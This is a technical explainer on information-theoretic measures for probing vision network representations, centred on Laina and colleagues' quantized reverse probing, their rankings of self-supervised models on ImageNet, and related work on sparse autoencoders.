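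The bias toward too many groups should matter less in the main comparison by Laina and colleagues, because they gave every network the same number of clusters. The scores still depend on the test-set size and on how evenly each network fills its clusters.

### Does the adjustment for chance solve the problem?

AMI is still biased when a researcher compares several groupings with one fixed reference. Random groupings all score zero on average, but their scores vary by different amounts, and the highest score tends to belong to a grouping with more clusters. Klede and colleagues report this from earlier work, along with the proposed remedy, *standardized mutual information*. It divides the excess over chance by its standard deviation, so it measures how surprising an agreement is rather than how many bits it contains. It was recommended for comparing more than three groupings when there are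 fewer than five items per table cell. The ImageNet table above has about a quarter of an item per cell.

The result also depends on how "random" is defined. AMI's reshuffling keeps the group sizes fixed, but repeated runs of a clustering algorithm such as K-means produce groups of varying sizes. Lim (2024), in *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection*, cites earlier work in which a more realistic model of chance reversed the ranking of some clusterings. Jerdee and colleagues object that reshuffling mostly produces nearly uniform tables, while the tables for two related labelings are far from uniform. By this argument, subtracting the 2.2 bits could be too large a correction for a probe that predicts labels well above chance.

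The reduced measure is also only a partial solution. Lim tested an earlier form of it, which uses a different estimate of the information needed to describe the table, on records of face-to-face contact among 217 office workers in 12 departments. An algorithm divided the workers into varying numbers of communities. The division that best matched the departments had 4 communities according to the reduced measure, 10 according to AMI and 17 according to NMI. Lim judged the division into 4 too simple and the division into 17 too fragmented.

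### Why mutual information can't rank representations

Correcting the scores for groups leaves a more basic problem with I(f(x); C), the information that the full representation holds about the concepts. By the data processing inequality, introduced earlier, it can't exceed I(x; C). The proof takes one line. Since x determines f(x), adding f(x) to x changes nothing, so

I(x; C) = I(f(x); C) + I(x; C | f(x)) ≥ I(f(x); C)

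The raw image therefore always ranks first by mutual information, but in practice nearly all other representations tie with it. Two different photographs almost never produce the same 2,048 numbers, so those numbers identify the photograph, and the photograph determines its concept vector. As in the case of one group per item, I(f(x); C) then equals H(C) for a well-trained network, an untrained one and a list of file numbers.

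*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about text. Giving each sentence a unique whole number preserves as much mutual information as the vectors of the language model BERT, though the numbers are far less useful.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the natural purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, so researchers should always use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the representation encodes a property or the probe has learned to compute it. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong target.

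The second view fits this question better, because a measure that gives the same result for file numbers can't show how a network arranges photographs.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve this by limiting who does the predicting. They fix a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the uncertainty that remains for the best member of the family:

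H_𝒱(C | f(x)) = the lowest expected cross-entropy of any predictor in 𝒱 that receives f(x)

*Usable information*, or V-information, is the improvement over the best predictor in the family that receives no input:

I_𝒱(f(x) → C) = H_𝒱(C) − H_𝒱(C | f(x))

The predictor family 𝒱 has to include predictors that ignore their input, so that extra input never makes the best prediction worse. Usable information is then never negative, and it is zero when the two variables are independent. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

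For example, suppose a representation consists of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a concept is present when the two are equal. The numbers determine the concept, so the mutual information is 1 bit. No linear probe can achieve a lower expected log loss than always predicting a 50% chance that the concept is present, so the linear usable information is 0. If the network adds the product of the two numbers as a third entry, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but a linear probe can read the concept off the third entry, so the usable information rises to 1 bit.

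Computation can create usable information, but by the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its decrypted text contain the same information about an opponent's plans, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted text.

This also explains why a linear probe's information estimate can rise from one layer to the next, even though the inequality implies that no layer can contain more information than the one before it. In the speech model that Choi and colleagues studied, the estimate for words was highest in the middle layers, which had made the words easier for a linear probe to recognise. When they fine-tuned the later layers too, they obtained higher estimates, which shows that the linear probe had missed information that was present.

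Mutual information between a representation and its concepts is the same in both directions, but *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasises that usable information generally depends on direction. A forward probe, which predicts a concept from the representation, and a reverse probe, which predicts the cluster from concepts, can therefore give different results even if both are linear.

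The estimate is still entropy minus held-out cross-entropy. Choi and colleagues read it as a lower bound on mutual information, which may be far below the true value, while Hewitt and colleagues read it as an estimate of the usable information for the probe's family. The second reading is more precise for a simple family. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors with bounded inputs and weights, the limit on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. No comparable guarantee exists for mutual information between variables with thousands of dimensions. However, every usable-information result depends on the chosen family, so the ranking of two networks may reverse if a researcher replaces linear probes with more flexible ones.

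### The cost of describing the probe

Usable information doesn't account for how much training the best probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that does. In their example, Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe too, so the total number of bits includes those that describe the probe.

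In the *online* version, Alice doesn't send the probe. She first sends a small portion of the labels without using a probe, and she and the receiver both train the same probe on it. She uses this probe to encode the next portion, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the representation, the probe becomes accurate early and the message stays short. The *variational* version explicitly counts the bits needed for the probe's weights.

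Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, an older language model, with two tasks. In one, the probe had to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb. In the other, a control task, each distinct word had a randomly chosen tag, so the probe could only memorise the tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: parts of speech | Accuracy: random tags | Message length: parts of speech | Message length: random tags |
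|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kbit | 267 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kbit | 470 kbit |

The message lengths are from the variational version, and the online version gave similar results. At layer 0, the message is longer for the random tags than for the grammatical tags, which suggests that the layer represents grammar better, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by only 5.6 percentage points, but the message for the random tags is more than five times as long.

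Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). The method requires choosing a family of probes, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, but Voita and Titov found that its results depended much less on the probe's settings than accuracy did.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
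|---|---|---|
| How often is the best guess right? | Accuracy | Compare it with the best guess made without the input |
| How many bits does a probe gain on new photographs? | Entropy minus held-out cross-entropy | An overconfident probe can make it far too low |
| Do two groupings of the same photographs agree, whatever the names? | AMI or reduced mutual information | AMI depends on a model of chance, and the reduced measure can be too strict |
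| How much of a fixed reference does a grouping capture? | Reduced mutual information, divided by its value for the reference | Swapping the two groupings changes the result |
| Which network makes a concept easiest to read? | Usable information, with the same family for every network | A different family may change the ranking |
| How much data or complexity does reading the concept take? | Description length | Compare only results for the same labels and photographs |

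Usable information is the most suitable starting point for a concept that the benchmark labels leave out. It is calculated in bits on held-out photographs, from two probes that both receive the benchmark label.

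## How does a probe from concepts to the representation work?

A *forward probe* predicts a concept or a label from the representation, as the linear probes of Alain and Bengio do. A *reverse probe* takes the concept vector and predicts where the network places the photograph among the others. Laina and colleagues call their version *quantized reverse probing* because it first replaces ("quantizes") the representation f(x) with the index of its cluster, K.

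### The procedure

1. Run every photograph in ImageNet's training set through the frozen network and store its representation. This is a list of 2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50 and 768 for the *vision transformers* (ViT) in the study, a newer design that cuts the picture into square patches.
2. Standardize the representations, so that each number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all photographs. Otherwise the numbers with the widest range would dominate the distances.
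3. Sort the representations into K = 1,000 clusters with K-means. This algorithm starts with 1,000 centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps, here 100 times. The result depends on the starting centres, so Laina and colleagues keep the best of five runs.
4. Attach a concept vector to every photograph. For the main ranking it has 2,343 entries, the 1,343 from the expert models and the 1,000 ImageNet labels.
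5. Train a linear model to predict the cluster from the concept vector.
6. Measure how well the model predicts the clusters of the 20% of photographs held back from training.

The probe in step 5 has the same form as the concept-to-label probe, with clusters in place of labels:

s(k) = b(k) + Σ w(k, i) c(i)

q(k | c) = exp s(k) / Σ exp s(j)

Here s(k) is the score of cluster k, q(k | c) is its probability, and w(k, i) is the weight of concept i for that cluster. The first sum runs over the concepts and the second over all clusters. There are about 2.3 million weights. After training, a researcher can look up the largest weights for a cluster to see which concepts set it apart.

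Subtracting the probe's held-out cross-entropy from the entropy of the clusters then gives a lower estimate of the mutual information I(K; C), as the previous section explains. The published scores are NMI and AMI, which Laina and colleagues appear to calculate from the probe's top predictions. They repeat the procedure for five clusterings of each network and report the average.

The method also takes little compute. The clusters and concept vectors are computed only once, and each pass over the training data then takes about two seconds. A standard forward probe on ImageNet usually runs the photographs through the network many times.

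### Why the representation has to be clustered

Forward probes would have given Laina and colleagues a separate accuracy for each concept, with no natural way to combine them. Detecting whether a picture contains text is a yes/no task, while naming the scene means choosing among 365 places, so an average of the two accuracies has no clear meaning. A reverse probe avoids this problem by using all the concepts in a single prediction.

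The probe could predict the 2,048 numbers directly, without clusters, and its score would be the average distance between predicted and actual vectors. But this distance depends on the scale of the representation. Doubling every number doubles the distance, even though the photographs are still arranged the same way relative to one another. Standardizing the numbers fixes the scale, but the score is still a distance and can't be read as an amount of information.

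Mutual information with the unclustered representation would not help either, because nearly every network would reach the maximum, and so would a list of file numbers. Clustering separates them. If someone assigns file numbers at random and K-means groups neighbouring numbers, no list of concepts can predict the groups, so the score is zero. A network scores high only if photographs that lie close together in its representation also share concepts. Every network has 1,000 clusters, so the entropy of K is at most log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits.

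The drawback of clustering is that it discards all differences within a cluster. A cluster contains almost 1,300 photographs on average, and any order among them does not count toward the reverse probe's score.

### Red and blue squares and circles

Laina and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two directions with a made-up dataset of coloured shapes. Each item is red or blue and a square or a circle, and a representation places it in a plane. The four kinds of item form four separate clusters. The following layout fits their description of the difficult case:

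| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | red squares | blue circles |
| Bottom | blue squares | red circles |

A forward probe for shape is right every time, because a vertical line separates squares from circles. A forward probe for colour is right only 50% of the time, since the red items are in opposite corners. (A line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four groups correctly. Training on cross-entropy doesn't produce this line, because always predicting 50% has the lowest loss, as in the earlier example with +1 and −1.)

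The reverse probe predicts the cluster from the colour and shape. It can give each cluster ten points for the right colour and ten for the right shape. For a red square, the top-left cluster scores 20, the blue-circle cluster scores 0 and the other two score 10. The formula above converts these scores into a probability of more than 99.99% for the correct cluster. The cross-entropy is practically zero, so the probe measures the full entropy of four equally common clusters, log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

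If red circles and blue circles swap places, a horizontal line separates the colours and both forward probes are always right. The reverse probe still measures 2 bits, because it uses only the cluster indices, not their positions. Laina and colleagues describe the difficult layout as one in which a model has discovered "red square" without identifying "red" in isolation. The reverse probe supports only the claim that the model has discovered "red square". The failed forward probe is needed to show that colour is not linearly readable on its own, which is a good reason to run both kinds of probe.

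### A grouping that the reverse probe misses

Laina and colleagues write that reverse probing handles combinations of attributes naturally. This is true if each combination has its own cluster, but a linear reverse probe can fail completely when one cluster contains opposite combinations.

Suppose a representation forms only two clusters. Cluster A contains the red squares and the blue circles, and cluster B contains the blue squares and the red circles. If the four kinds are equally common, the clusters have an entropy of 1 bit. Colour and shape together determine the cluster, so the true mutual information between these two concepts and the clusters is also 1 bit.

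A linear probe can add or subtract an amount u for colour and an amount v for shape, starting from a constant d. A positive total favours cluster A:

| Item | Correct cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | A | d + u + v |
| Blue circle | A | d − u − v |
| Blue square | B | d − u + v |
| Red circle | B | d + u − v |

Both A totals should be positive and both B totals should be negative, but each pair adds up to 2d. Since 2d can't be both positive and negative, no choice of u, v and d works.

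The probe can't gain even a fraction of a bit. Let m be the total for an item in A and the negative of the total for an item in B, so that a large m means a confident correct answer. The average of m over the four items is zero for any u, v and d. The loss on one item, log₂(1 + e^(−m)), is convex in m, so its average is at least its value at m = 0, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The best linear probe therefore has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, the same as guessing, and it measures 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

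Adding "red square" to the concept list solves the problem, since a linear probe can then give that combination its own weight. But a list of 2,343 concepts has about 2.7 million pairs. More clusters might help if the red squares and blue circles form separate groups within A, but not if the network mixes them.

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, would also find the missing bit. The usual objection to flexible probes is weaker for a reverse probe, which never receives the picture and so can't learn to recognise anything in it. Still, a long concept vector nearly identifies an individual photograph, so with enough data a very flexible probe might predict clusters from combinations of concepts that no person would find meaningful. A low score from the linear probe is best read as a failure to describe the clusters by adding up concepts, since the concepts may still be related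 to the clusters in other ways.

### The 2022 ranking

Laina and colleagues compared each network's reverse-probe score with its linear accuracy, the share of ImageNet photographs that a forward linear probe labels correctly. They took the linear accuracies from the papers that introduced the networks. These are some of the results published in 2022:

| Design | Training method | Linear accuracy (%) | NMI of reverse probe |
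|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OBoW | 73.8 | 71.50 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 | 74.6 | 71.45 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.3 | 68.79 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 75.3 | 68.73 |
| ResNet-50 | With labels | not given | 83.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | 78.2 | 81.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3 | 76.7 | 79.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | With labels | not given | 94.36 |

The first four training methods use no labels. MoCo-v3 learns to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same photograph and different vectors to different photographs, while DINO compares only copies of the same photograph. SwAV sorts photographs into clusters during training and learns to assign altered copies of a photograph to the same cluster. OBoW predicts which of a set of typical local patterns, or "visual words", a photograph contains.

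Linear accuracy and NMI agree fairly well across the ResNet-50 models, but they disagree about which models are best. DINO and SwAV have the highest linear accuracy but score almost three points below MoCo-v3 and OBoW on NMI. The scores vary by only about 0.1 between clusterings, so randomness in K-means doesn't explain the gap. Random variation in training still could, since each entry is a single trained network. The order of OBoW and MoCo-v3 means little, because they are practically tied on NMI and MoCo-v3 is ahead on AMI and on the share of clusters predicted correctly.

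Longer training can also move linear accuracy and NMI in opposite directions. Training SwAV for 800 passes over the data instead of 200 raised its linear accuracy from 73.9% to 75.3% but lowered its NMI from 69.2 to 68.8. For MoCo-v2, the predecessor of MoCo-v3, the same increase in training raised linear accuracy from 67.7% to 71.1% and NMI from 64.8 to 69.0.

Changing the network design had a larger effect than changing the training method. DINO's linear accuracy is only 2.9 points higher on the vision transformer than on the ResNet-50, but its NMI is 12.7 points higher. DINO overtakes MoCo-v3 on the vision transformer, but Laina and colleagues don't regard that comparison as fair because DINO trained for longer (800 passes against 300).

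They call the score a measure of interpretability, but it depends heavily on how closely the clusters match ImageNet's own labels, which are part of the concept vector. This explains why the networks trained on labels are so far ahead. These networks also have the advantage of having already learned the labels of all the photographs, even the held-out ones, because all of them come from ImageNet's training set.

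The expert models' mistakes also make a cluster based on an attribute such as an object's material harder to predict than one based on a label. Laina and colleagues argue that these errors are small compared with how loosely concepts and representations are related, but they don't measure this. The ranking therefore can't show whether a network records more than the labels.

### Does the number of clusters matter?

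The mutual information between clusters and concepts tends to rise with the number of clusters, K. If every cluster splits in two, the finer grouping still contains all the information in the coarser one and may contain more. In the extreme case, each photograph is its own cluster, and the cluster labels are just file numbers. The probe couldn't measure anything then, because a held-out photograph's cluster would have no training examples.

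Laina and colleagues tested six values of K from 500 to 3,000. The ranking stayed mostly the same from K = 1,000 upwards, with MoCo-v3, OBoW and DeepCluster-v2 at the top and drawing closer together as K grew. However, BYOL, which like DINO uses only matching copies, caught up with the leaders at high K, while PCL-v2, which uses clusters in training, fell behind.

The scores are not comparable between different values of K. SeLa-v1, another method that trains on clusters, has an NMI of 59.9 and an AMI of 49.0 with 1,000 clusters. With 3,000 clusters, its NMI rises to 64.7 but its AMI drops to 37.4. Much of the higher NMI is chance agreement, which grows with the number of clusters.

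There's no right value of K, because K determines how large a difference in the representation must be for the clusters to reflect it. A network may separate French horns with a player from horns on their own, but if that difference is small compared with the differences between objects, K-means with 1,000 clusters will put all the horn pictures in one cluster, and the probe won't detect the player. The number of ImageNet labels also happens to be 1,000, so this choice of K suits networks that sort photographs by label.

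### Do the results carry over to photographs of places?

Laina and colleagues repeated the test for four networks on Places-365, a collection of photographs labeled by type of place. They didn't retrain the networks, but they fitted new clusters and probes to these photographs. They also left the ImageNet labels out of the concept vector and used the dataset's place labels instead of the expert's predictions.

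| Training method | NMI with K = 500 | NMI with K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster-v2 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| SwAV | 57.3 | 58.0 |
| SeLa-v2 | 57.0 | 56.7 |
| MoCo-v2 | 54.4 | 54.8 |

Laina and colleagues conclude that the ranking generally holds. DeepCluster-v2 is first on both datasets, but SwAV ranks above SeLa-v2 on this one and below it on ImageNet. Three of the four networks tested were trained with clusters, and MoCo-v3 and OBoW are missing, so the experiment doesn't test the most surprising part of the ImageNet ranking. It is also an easier test than the one on ObjectNet photographs, where they kept the old clusters and probes and the scores fell sharply.

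### Does clustering favour methods trained by clustering?

Methods that use clusters in training tend to have higher NMI than others with similar linear accuracy. PCL-v2, for example, has a linear accuracy of only 67.6%, but its NMI of 68.9 is slightly higher than DINO's on a ResNet-50. These methods may have learned more meaningful groups, or they may simply produce vectors in compact clumps, which K-means is good at finding.

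Laina and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that MoCo-v3, one of the two highest-ranked ResNet-50 models, doesn't use clusters in training, and that OBoW differs from the usual clustering methods. They add that SeLa and DeepCluster-v2 form their clusters with algorithms other than the K-means used in the test. Both train with 3,000 clusters, so there is no reason to expect them to have an advantage at every K, yet the ranking hardly depends on K.

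MoCo-v3 is a good counterexample, and SwAV's modest score is also evidence against a large bias. OBoW is less convincing, because Laina and colleagues list it elsewhere in the study among the methods that use clustering. The differences between the algorithms aren't strong evidence against bias either, since all of them reward compact groups.

Another of their experiments shows that the choice of clustering algorithm can matter more than the gaps between the leading networks. SCAN is a model that assigns photographs to 1,000 groups itself. The reverse probe scored an NMI of 73.8 on these groups and 69.0 on K-means clusters of the same model's vectors. For SeLa-v1, K-means clusters scored higher, at 64.7 compared with 62.0 for the model's own groups. A reverse-probe score therefore depends on both the representation and the method used to group it. A network that represents a concept as a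 gradual change, with no gaps between groups, may score poorly even though a forward probe can easily predict the concept.

### An earlier test with visual words

A year earlier, in *Explaining Self-Supervised Image Representations with Visual Probing*, Basaj, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues had also compared self-supervised networks by the concepts they contain, but with forward probes. They cut photographs into small regions, represented the regions with a separate network trained on ImageNet labels, and clustered these representations. They treated each cluster as a visual word and kept the 100 most relevant. This study used clustering to produce the concepts, whereas reverse probing uses it to simplify the representation being tested.

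For each word, a linear probe then predicted from the representation whether the photograph contained that word. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the probe ranks a random photograph with the word above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training method | Linear accuracy (%) | Average AUC for visual words |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 60.6 | 0.790 |
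| SimCLR-v2 | 71.7 | 0.800 |
| BYOL | 72.3 | 0.795 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 0.761 |

SwAV has the highest linear accuracy but the lowest score for visual words, and it ranks lower in both kinds of probing than on the benchmark. The results for MoCo-v1 differ between the two. Basaj and colleagues rank it above SwAV, but its NMI in the reverse test is only 55.9, about 13 points below SwAV's. A forward probe for a visual word succeeds if a small region leaves any linearly readable trace in the vector, whereas a reverse probe succeeds only if the concepts account for how whole photographs cluster. So MoCo-v1 could record the parts of a picture well without grouping pictures by them.

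### Finding concepts without a preset list

Both tests can only find concepts that somebody has listed or extracted with another network. More recent work looks for recurring components in the representation itself, usually with sparse autoencoders. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied one to DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer that succeeded DINO.

DINOv2 turns a picture into 261 vectors of 768 numbers each. Most of them belong to patches of the picture, and a few, including four called registers, don't belong to any particular place. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of 32,000 directions and rebuilds each vector a as a weighted sum of about eight of them:

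a ≈ Σ z(i) d(i)

Here d(i) is a direction in the dictionary, and z(i) is its non-negative weight in the vector. Training makes the rebuilt vectors as similar as possible to the originals, and they account for more than 88% of the variance in the originals. After training, researchers name a direction by looking at the pictures and patches where its weight is high.

Some of the directions correspond to properties that few people would have thought to list. For each ImageNet class, Fel and colleagues typically found one direction that is active on the object, such as a rabbit, and another that is active everywhere else in the picture, but only if the picture contains a rabbit. They call the second kind "elsewhere" concepts. Other directions follow the outlines of objects or respond to depth cues such as converging lines, shadows and changes in texture. Hundreds are active only in the registers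 and correspond to properties of the whole picture, including lighting, motion blur and wide-angle lens distortion. The list that Laina and colleagues used has a few entries for photographic style but none for most of these properties.

Naming a direction by looking at examples is subjective, but rendered scenes allow a stricter check because their properties are known exactly. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) looks for blocks of three directions in DINOv3, the next model in the series. In pictures of computer-generated objects with the sun moving around them, the strength of one block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. The same block also tracked the illumination on four other 3D models, including a cow and a teapot.

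*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) stays closer to reverse probing. It sorts the vectors of V-JEPA 2, a video model, into eight groups without predefined names. The groups shared between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information with the kind of action in the video. This is small even against the most they could share, which is 1 bit because each experiment contrasts two kinds of action. Liu instead compares it with a maximum of 3 bits, the entropy of eight equally common groups. The videos of the two actions may also differ in their backgrounds, so the groups don't necessarily reflect movement.

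### Comparing networks without a shared list

Giving up the preset list also removes the common scale that Laina and colleagues used to rank more than twenty networks. Each network gets its own dictionary, and the directions in one are not matched to those in another. Even for a single network, the dictionary depends partly on the method. *Archetypal SAE* found that small changes to the training data can produce a very different dictionary.

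*Archetypal SAE* (2025) remedies the problem by requiring every direction to be an average of vectors that the network produces. Fel and colleagues adopted this method for DINOv2.

We can't count a network's concepts by counting directions. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show that autoencoders often split one concept over several directions, so the direction for "grass" is inactive on some image patches in the middle of a lawn. They attribute this partly to a training objective that treats each patch separately, although neighbouring patches usually show the same thing. A version that takes the neighbours into account recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data.

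Researchers don't have a reliable general score for the quality of a dictionary, though one might restore some comparability. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested a score based on language models. One model infers a concept from descriptions of patches where a direction is active. A model then uses this concept to predict the direction's activity on other patches, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The score didn't correlate with any of the standard measures, and those didn't correlate with one another. A ranking of networks would therefore depend on which measure the researcher picked.

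Another approach is to train one dictionary for several networks at once, as *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does, so that each direction has the same index for every network. However, *SPARC* (2025) points out that a concept in such a dictionary can still be active for one network and inactive for another on the same input, and proposes a training method to align the activations. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates shared directions, for things like clouds and children, from private ones that depend strongly on a specific model. Only the shared directions offer a common scale, and they leave out anything specific to one network.

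Treating concepts as directions may also be a problem. Fel and colleagues found that the directions in their DINOv2 dictionary overlap more than the theory behind sparse autoencoders assumes. They suggest that a vector combines positions in several regions, such as near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. If they are right, a single K-means cluster is also too coarse a summary, because it gives each photograph one position instead of several.

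The two approaches can still be combined. A researcher could use a dictionary to discover a property such as motion blur, build an expert model that detects it independently of the network, and add the property to the concept vector. A reverse probe could then measure how much the new entry helps predict each network's clusters, using the same K for every network.

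## What does the representation hold once the labels are known?

The main ranking by Laina and colleagues can't show what a network represents beyond the ImageNet labels, because the concept vector includes those labels. Measuring this requires separating how well the labels alone predict the clusters from how much the other concepts improve the prediction.

### The chain rule

The total information that the labels Y and the concepts C provide about the cluster K is the drop in uncertainty from knowing neither to knowing both. We can split it by supposing that someone learns the label first and the concepts second:

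I(K; (C, Y)) = H(K) − H(K | C, Y)

= [H(K) − H(K | Y)] + [H(K | Y) − H(K | C, Y)]

= I(K; Y) + I(K; C | Y)

This is the *chain rule* for mutual information. The last term is the *conditional mutual information*, the average number of bits that knowing the concepts saves when describing the cluster to someone who already knows the label.

In the earlier example, where the network has separate clusters for the indoor and outdoor photographs of each breed, the total is 3 bits, 2 from the breed and 1 from the location.

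Measuring I(K; C) without the labels would not answer the question, because it can be larger or smaller than I(K; C | Y). It can be larger when, for example, faces merely tend to accompany instruments. It can be smaller in the earlier grouping, where cluster A holds red squares and blue circles and cluster B holds the other items. Colour alone provides no information about the cluster there, but if the label is the shape, colour provides a full bit, because a red square has to be in A and a red circle in B.

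### What each group of concepts adds to the labels

Laina and colleagues trained reverse probes that received only the true ImageNet labels, then trained others that received the labels and one group of concepts. The table gives the NMI of the first probe and the change for each group:

| Network | Labels only | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Textures | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.70 | +2.73 | +2.92 | +2.93 | +1.04 | +0.21 |
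| MoCo-v2 | 57.39 | +2.43 | +2.09 | +2.03 | +0.43 | −0.24 |
| SwAV | 61.94 | +2.42 | +1.92 | +2.01 | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| SeLa-v2 | 63.29 | +2.23 | +1.69 | +1.69 | +0.03 | −0.45 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 64.29 | +2.17 | +1.54 | +1.70 | +0.12 | −0.35 |
| OBoW | 64.73 | +2.77 | +1.82 | +2.13 | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.69 | +1.51 | +0.32 | +0.21 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

This result is much better evidence than the 46.8% accuracy in the appendix, because it involves the networks and both probes receive the label. In six of the seven networks, objects, scenes and materials each add at least 1.5 NMI points. If the clusters and the predictions both have an entropy of about 10 bits, one NMI point is roughly 0.1 bits, so these gains are about 0.15 to 0.3 bits per photograph. The 114 material entries add about as much as the 467 scene entries.

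The object gains are harder to interpret because the object concepts overlap with ImageNet's own classes. Volkov and colleagues found objects from several classes in a third of the photographs, so some of the gain may come from a second object that belongs to an ImageNet class but isn't covered by the photograph's single label.

MoCo-v3 has the highest score from labels alone and the smallest gains from objects, scenes and materials. Laina and colleagues conclude that it shares very little information with concepts other than the ImageNet labels, even though it never trained on those labels. But these other concepts seem to contribute more in their main ranking, where MoCo-v3 has an NMI of 71.45 with all the concept groups and the labels together. That is 3.8 points above its score from labels alone, while the five separate changes in the table add up to only 1.3 points.

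The chain rule explains why separate gains need not add up to the joint gain. For two groups of concepts, C₁ and C₂,

I(K; (C₁, C₂) | Y) = I(K; C₁ | Y) + I(K; C₂ | Y, C₁)

Knowing the first group may make the second less useful, as when both record snow, or more useful. For MoCo-v1, the separate gains add up to 9.8 points and the joint gain is 8.2, which suggests overlap. For MoCo-v3, the groups may be more useful together, or errors in the separate measurements may have hidden part of their contribution. Either way, MoCo-v3's joint gain of 3.8 points is well below MoCo-v1's, so the contrast between the two networks remains. This comparison assumes that both experiments used the same networks and training settings.

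### Why some changes are negative

Learning more about a photograph can't reduce the true information, because I(K; C | Y) is an average of the mutual information within each label, and mutual information is never negative. Hewitt and colleagues prove that conditional usable information is never negative either. A linear probe can give the new concepts a weight of zero, so adding them can't make the best possible probe worse.

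The negative entries must therefore come from how the experiment estimates the information. Training may not find the best probe. With 1,000 clusters, the 13 entries in the "other" group add 13,000 weights, some of which will fit coincidences in the training photographs that don't recur in the held-out ones.

The score can also fall because of how it is calculated. Training minimises cross-entropy, while NMI appears to use only the probe's top guess, so a new concept can improve the probabilities and still make the top guesses slightly worse. NMI also divides by the average entropy of the clusters and the guesses, so it can fall if the probe spreads its guesses over more clusters. The code would show how the team calculated the score, but in November 2025 the project's repository, *Quantized Reverse Probing*, contained only a notice that the code was coming soon.

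Random variation between clusterings is unlikely to explain these losses, because it is typically about 0.1 points or less, and the "other" group lowered the NMI by 0.15 to 0.45 for six of the seven networks. Errors of this size also make the small gains uncertain. MoCo-v3's gains of 0.32 from scenes and 0.21 from materials are no larger than the losses we know to be errors, so the true gains could be close to zero or several times larger.

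As a control to measure the error, a researcher could shuffle the concept vectors among photographs with the same label and train the second probe again. The shuffled concepts would still be just as closely related to the label, but they would carry no information about the cluster beyond what the label provides. Any remaining change in the score would be error, which the researcher could subtract from the original result.

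### Two clusters of French horns

Laina and colleagues also looked for clusters that the labels did not distinguish. They trained a probe on the labels alone and listed the pairs of clusters it often confused. They then trained a second probe with a group of concepts added and picked out the pairs it confused much less often. Finally, they compared the second probe's weights for the two clusters in each pair to see which concepts separated them.

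One such pair came from MoCo-v2, which was trained without labels. The label "French horn" describes both clusters, so the first probe could not separate them. The concept "person" and related ones such as "human hand" and "human face" distinguished them, because one cluster contains horns with people and the other contains horns without them.

Other concept groups separated other pairs:

| Concepts added | Difference between the clusters |
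|---|---|
| Objects | Two clusters of "hockey puck" photographs, distinguished by people and sports equipment |
| Scenes | Volcanoes, or mountains and creeks |
| Scenes | Flying birds, or perched birds |
| Scenes | The inside of a building, or its outside |
| Materials | A cluster of shipwrecks, which the second probe predicts more accurately |
| Textures | Whole fruit, or cut fruit |
| Textures | Peacocks with their plumage open, or closed |

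These examples show particular distinctions that a network makes and the concepts that describe them, which the averages in the previous table cannot show. The best examples are pairs of clusters with the same label, such as the French horns and the hockey pucks. In other pairs the labels are only similar, so part of the difference may already be in ImageNet's taxonomy.

The researchers chose these pairs because the confusion had dropped, so the examples don't show how common such splits are. A thousand clusters form 499,500 pairs, and the researchers don't report how many improved. They do report that all the networks appeared to separate pictures of some objects, including musical instruments, by whether people were present.

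### A large effect with a small average

A network can make a sharp distinction within one class without a visible change in its overall score. The conditional information is a weighted average over the labels:

I(K; C | Y) = Σ p(y) I(K; C | Y = y)

Suppose the French horn photographs fall into two equal-sized clusters, and people appear in 90% of one and 10% of the other. Half of all the horn photographs then show a person, so the uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a person is 1 bit. Knowing the cluster reduces this to 0.469 bits. Within this class, the clusters and the concept therefore share 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits, more than half of the 1-bit maximum.

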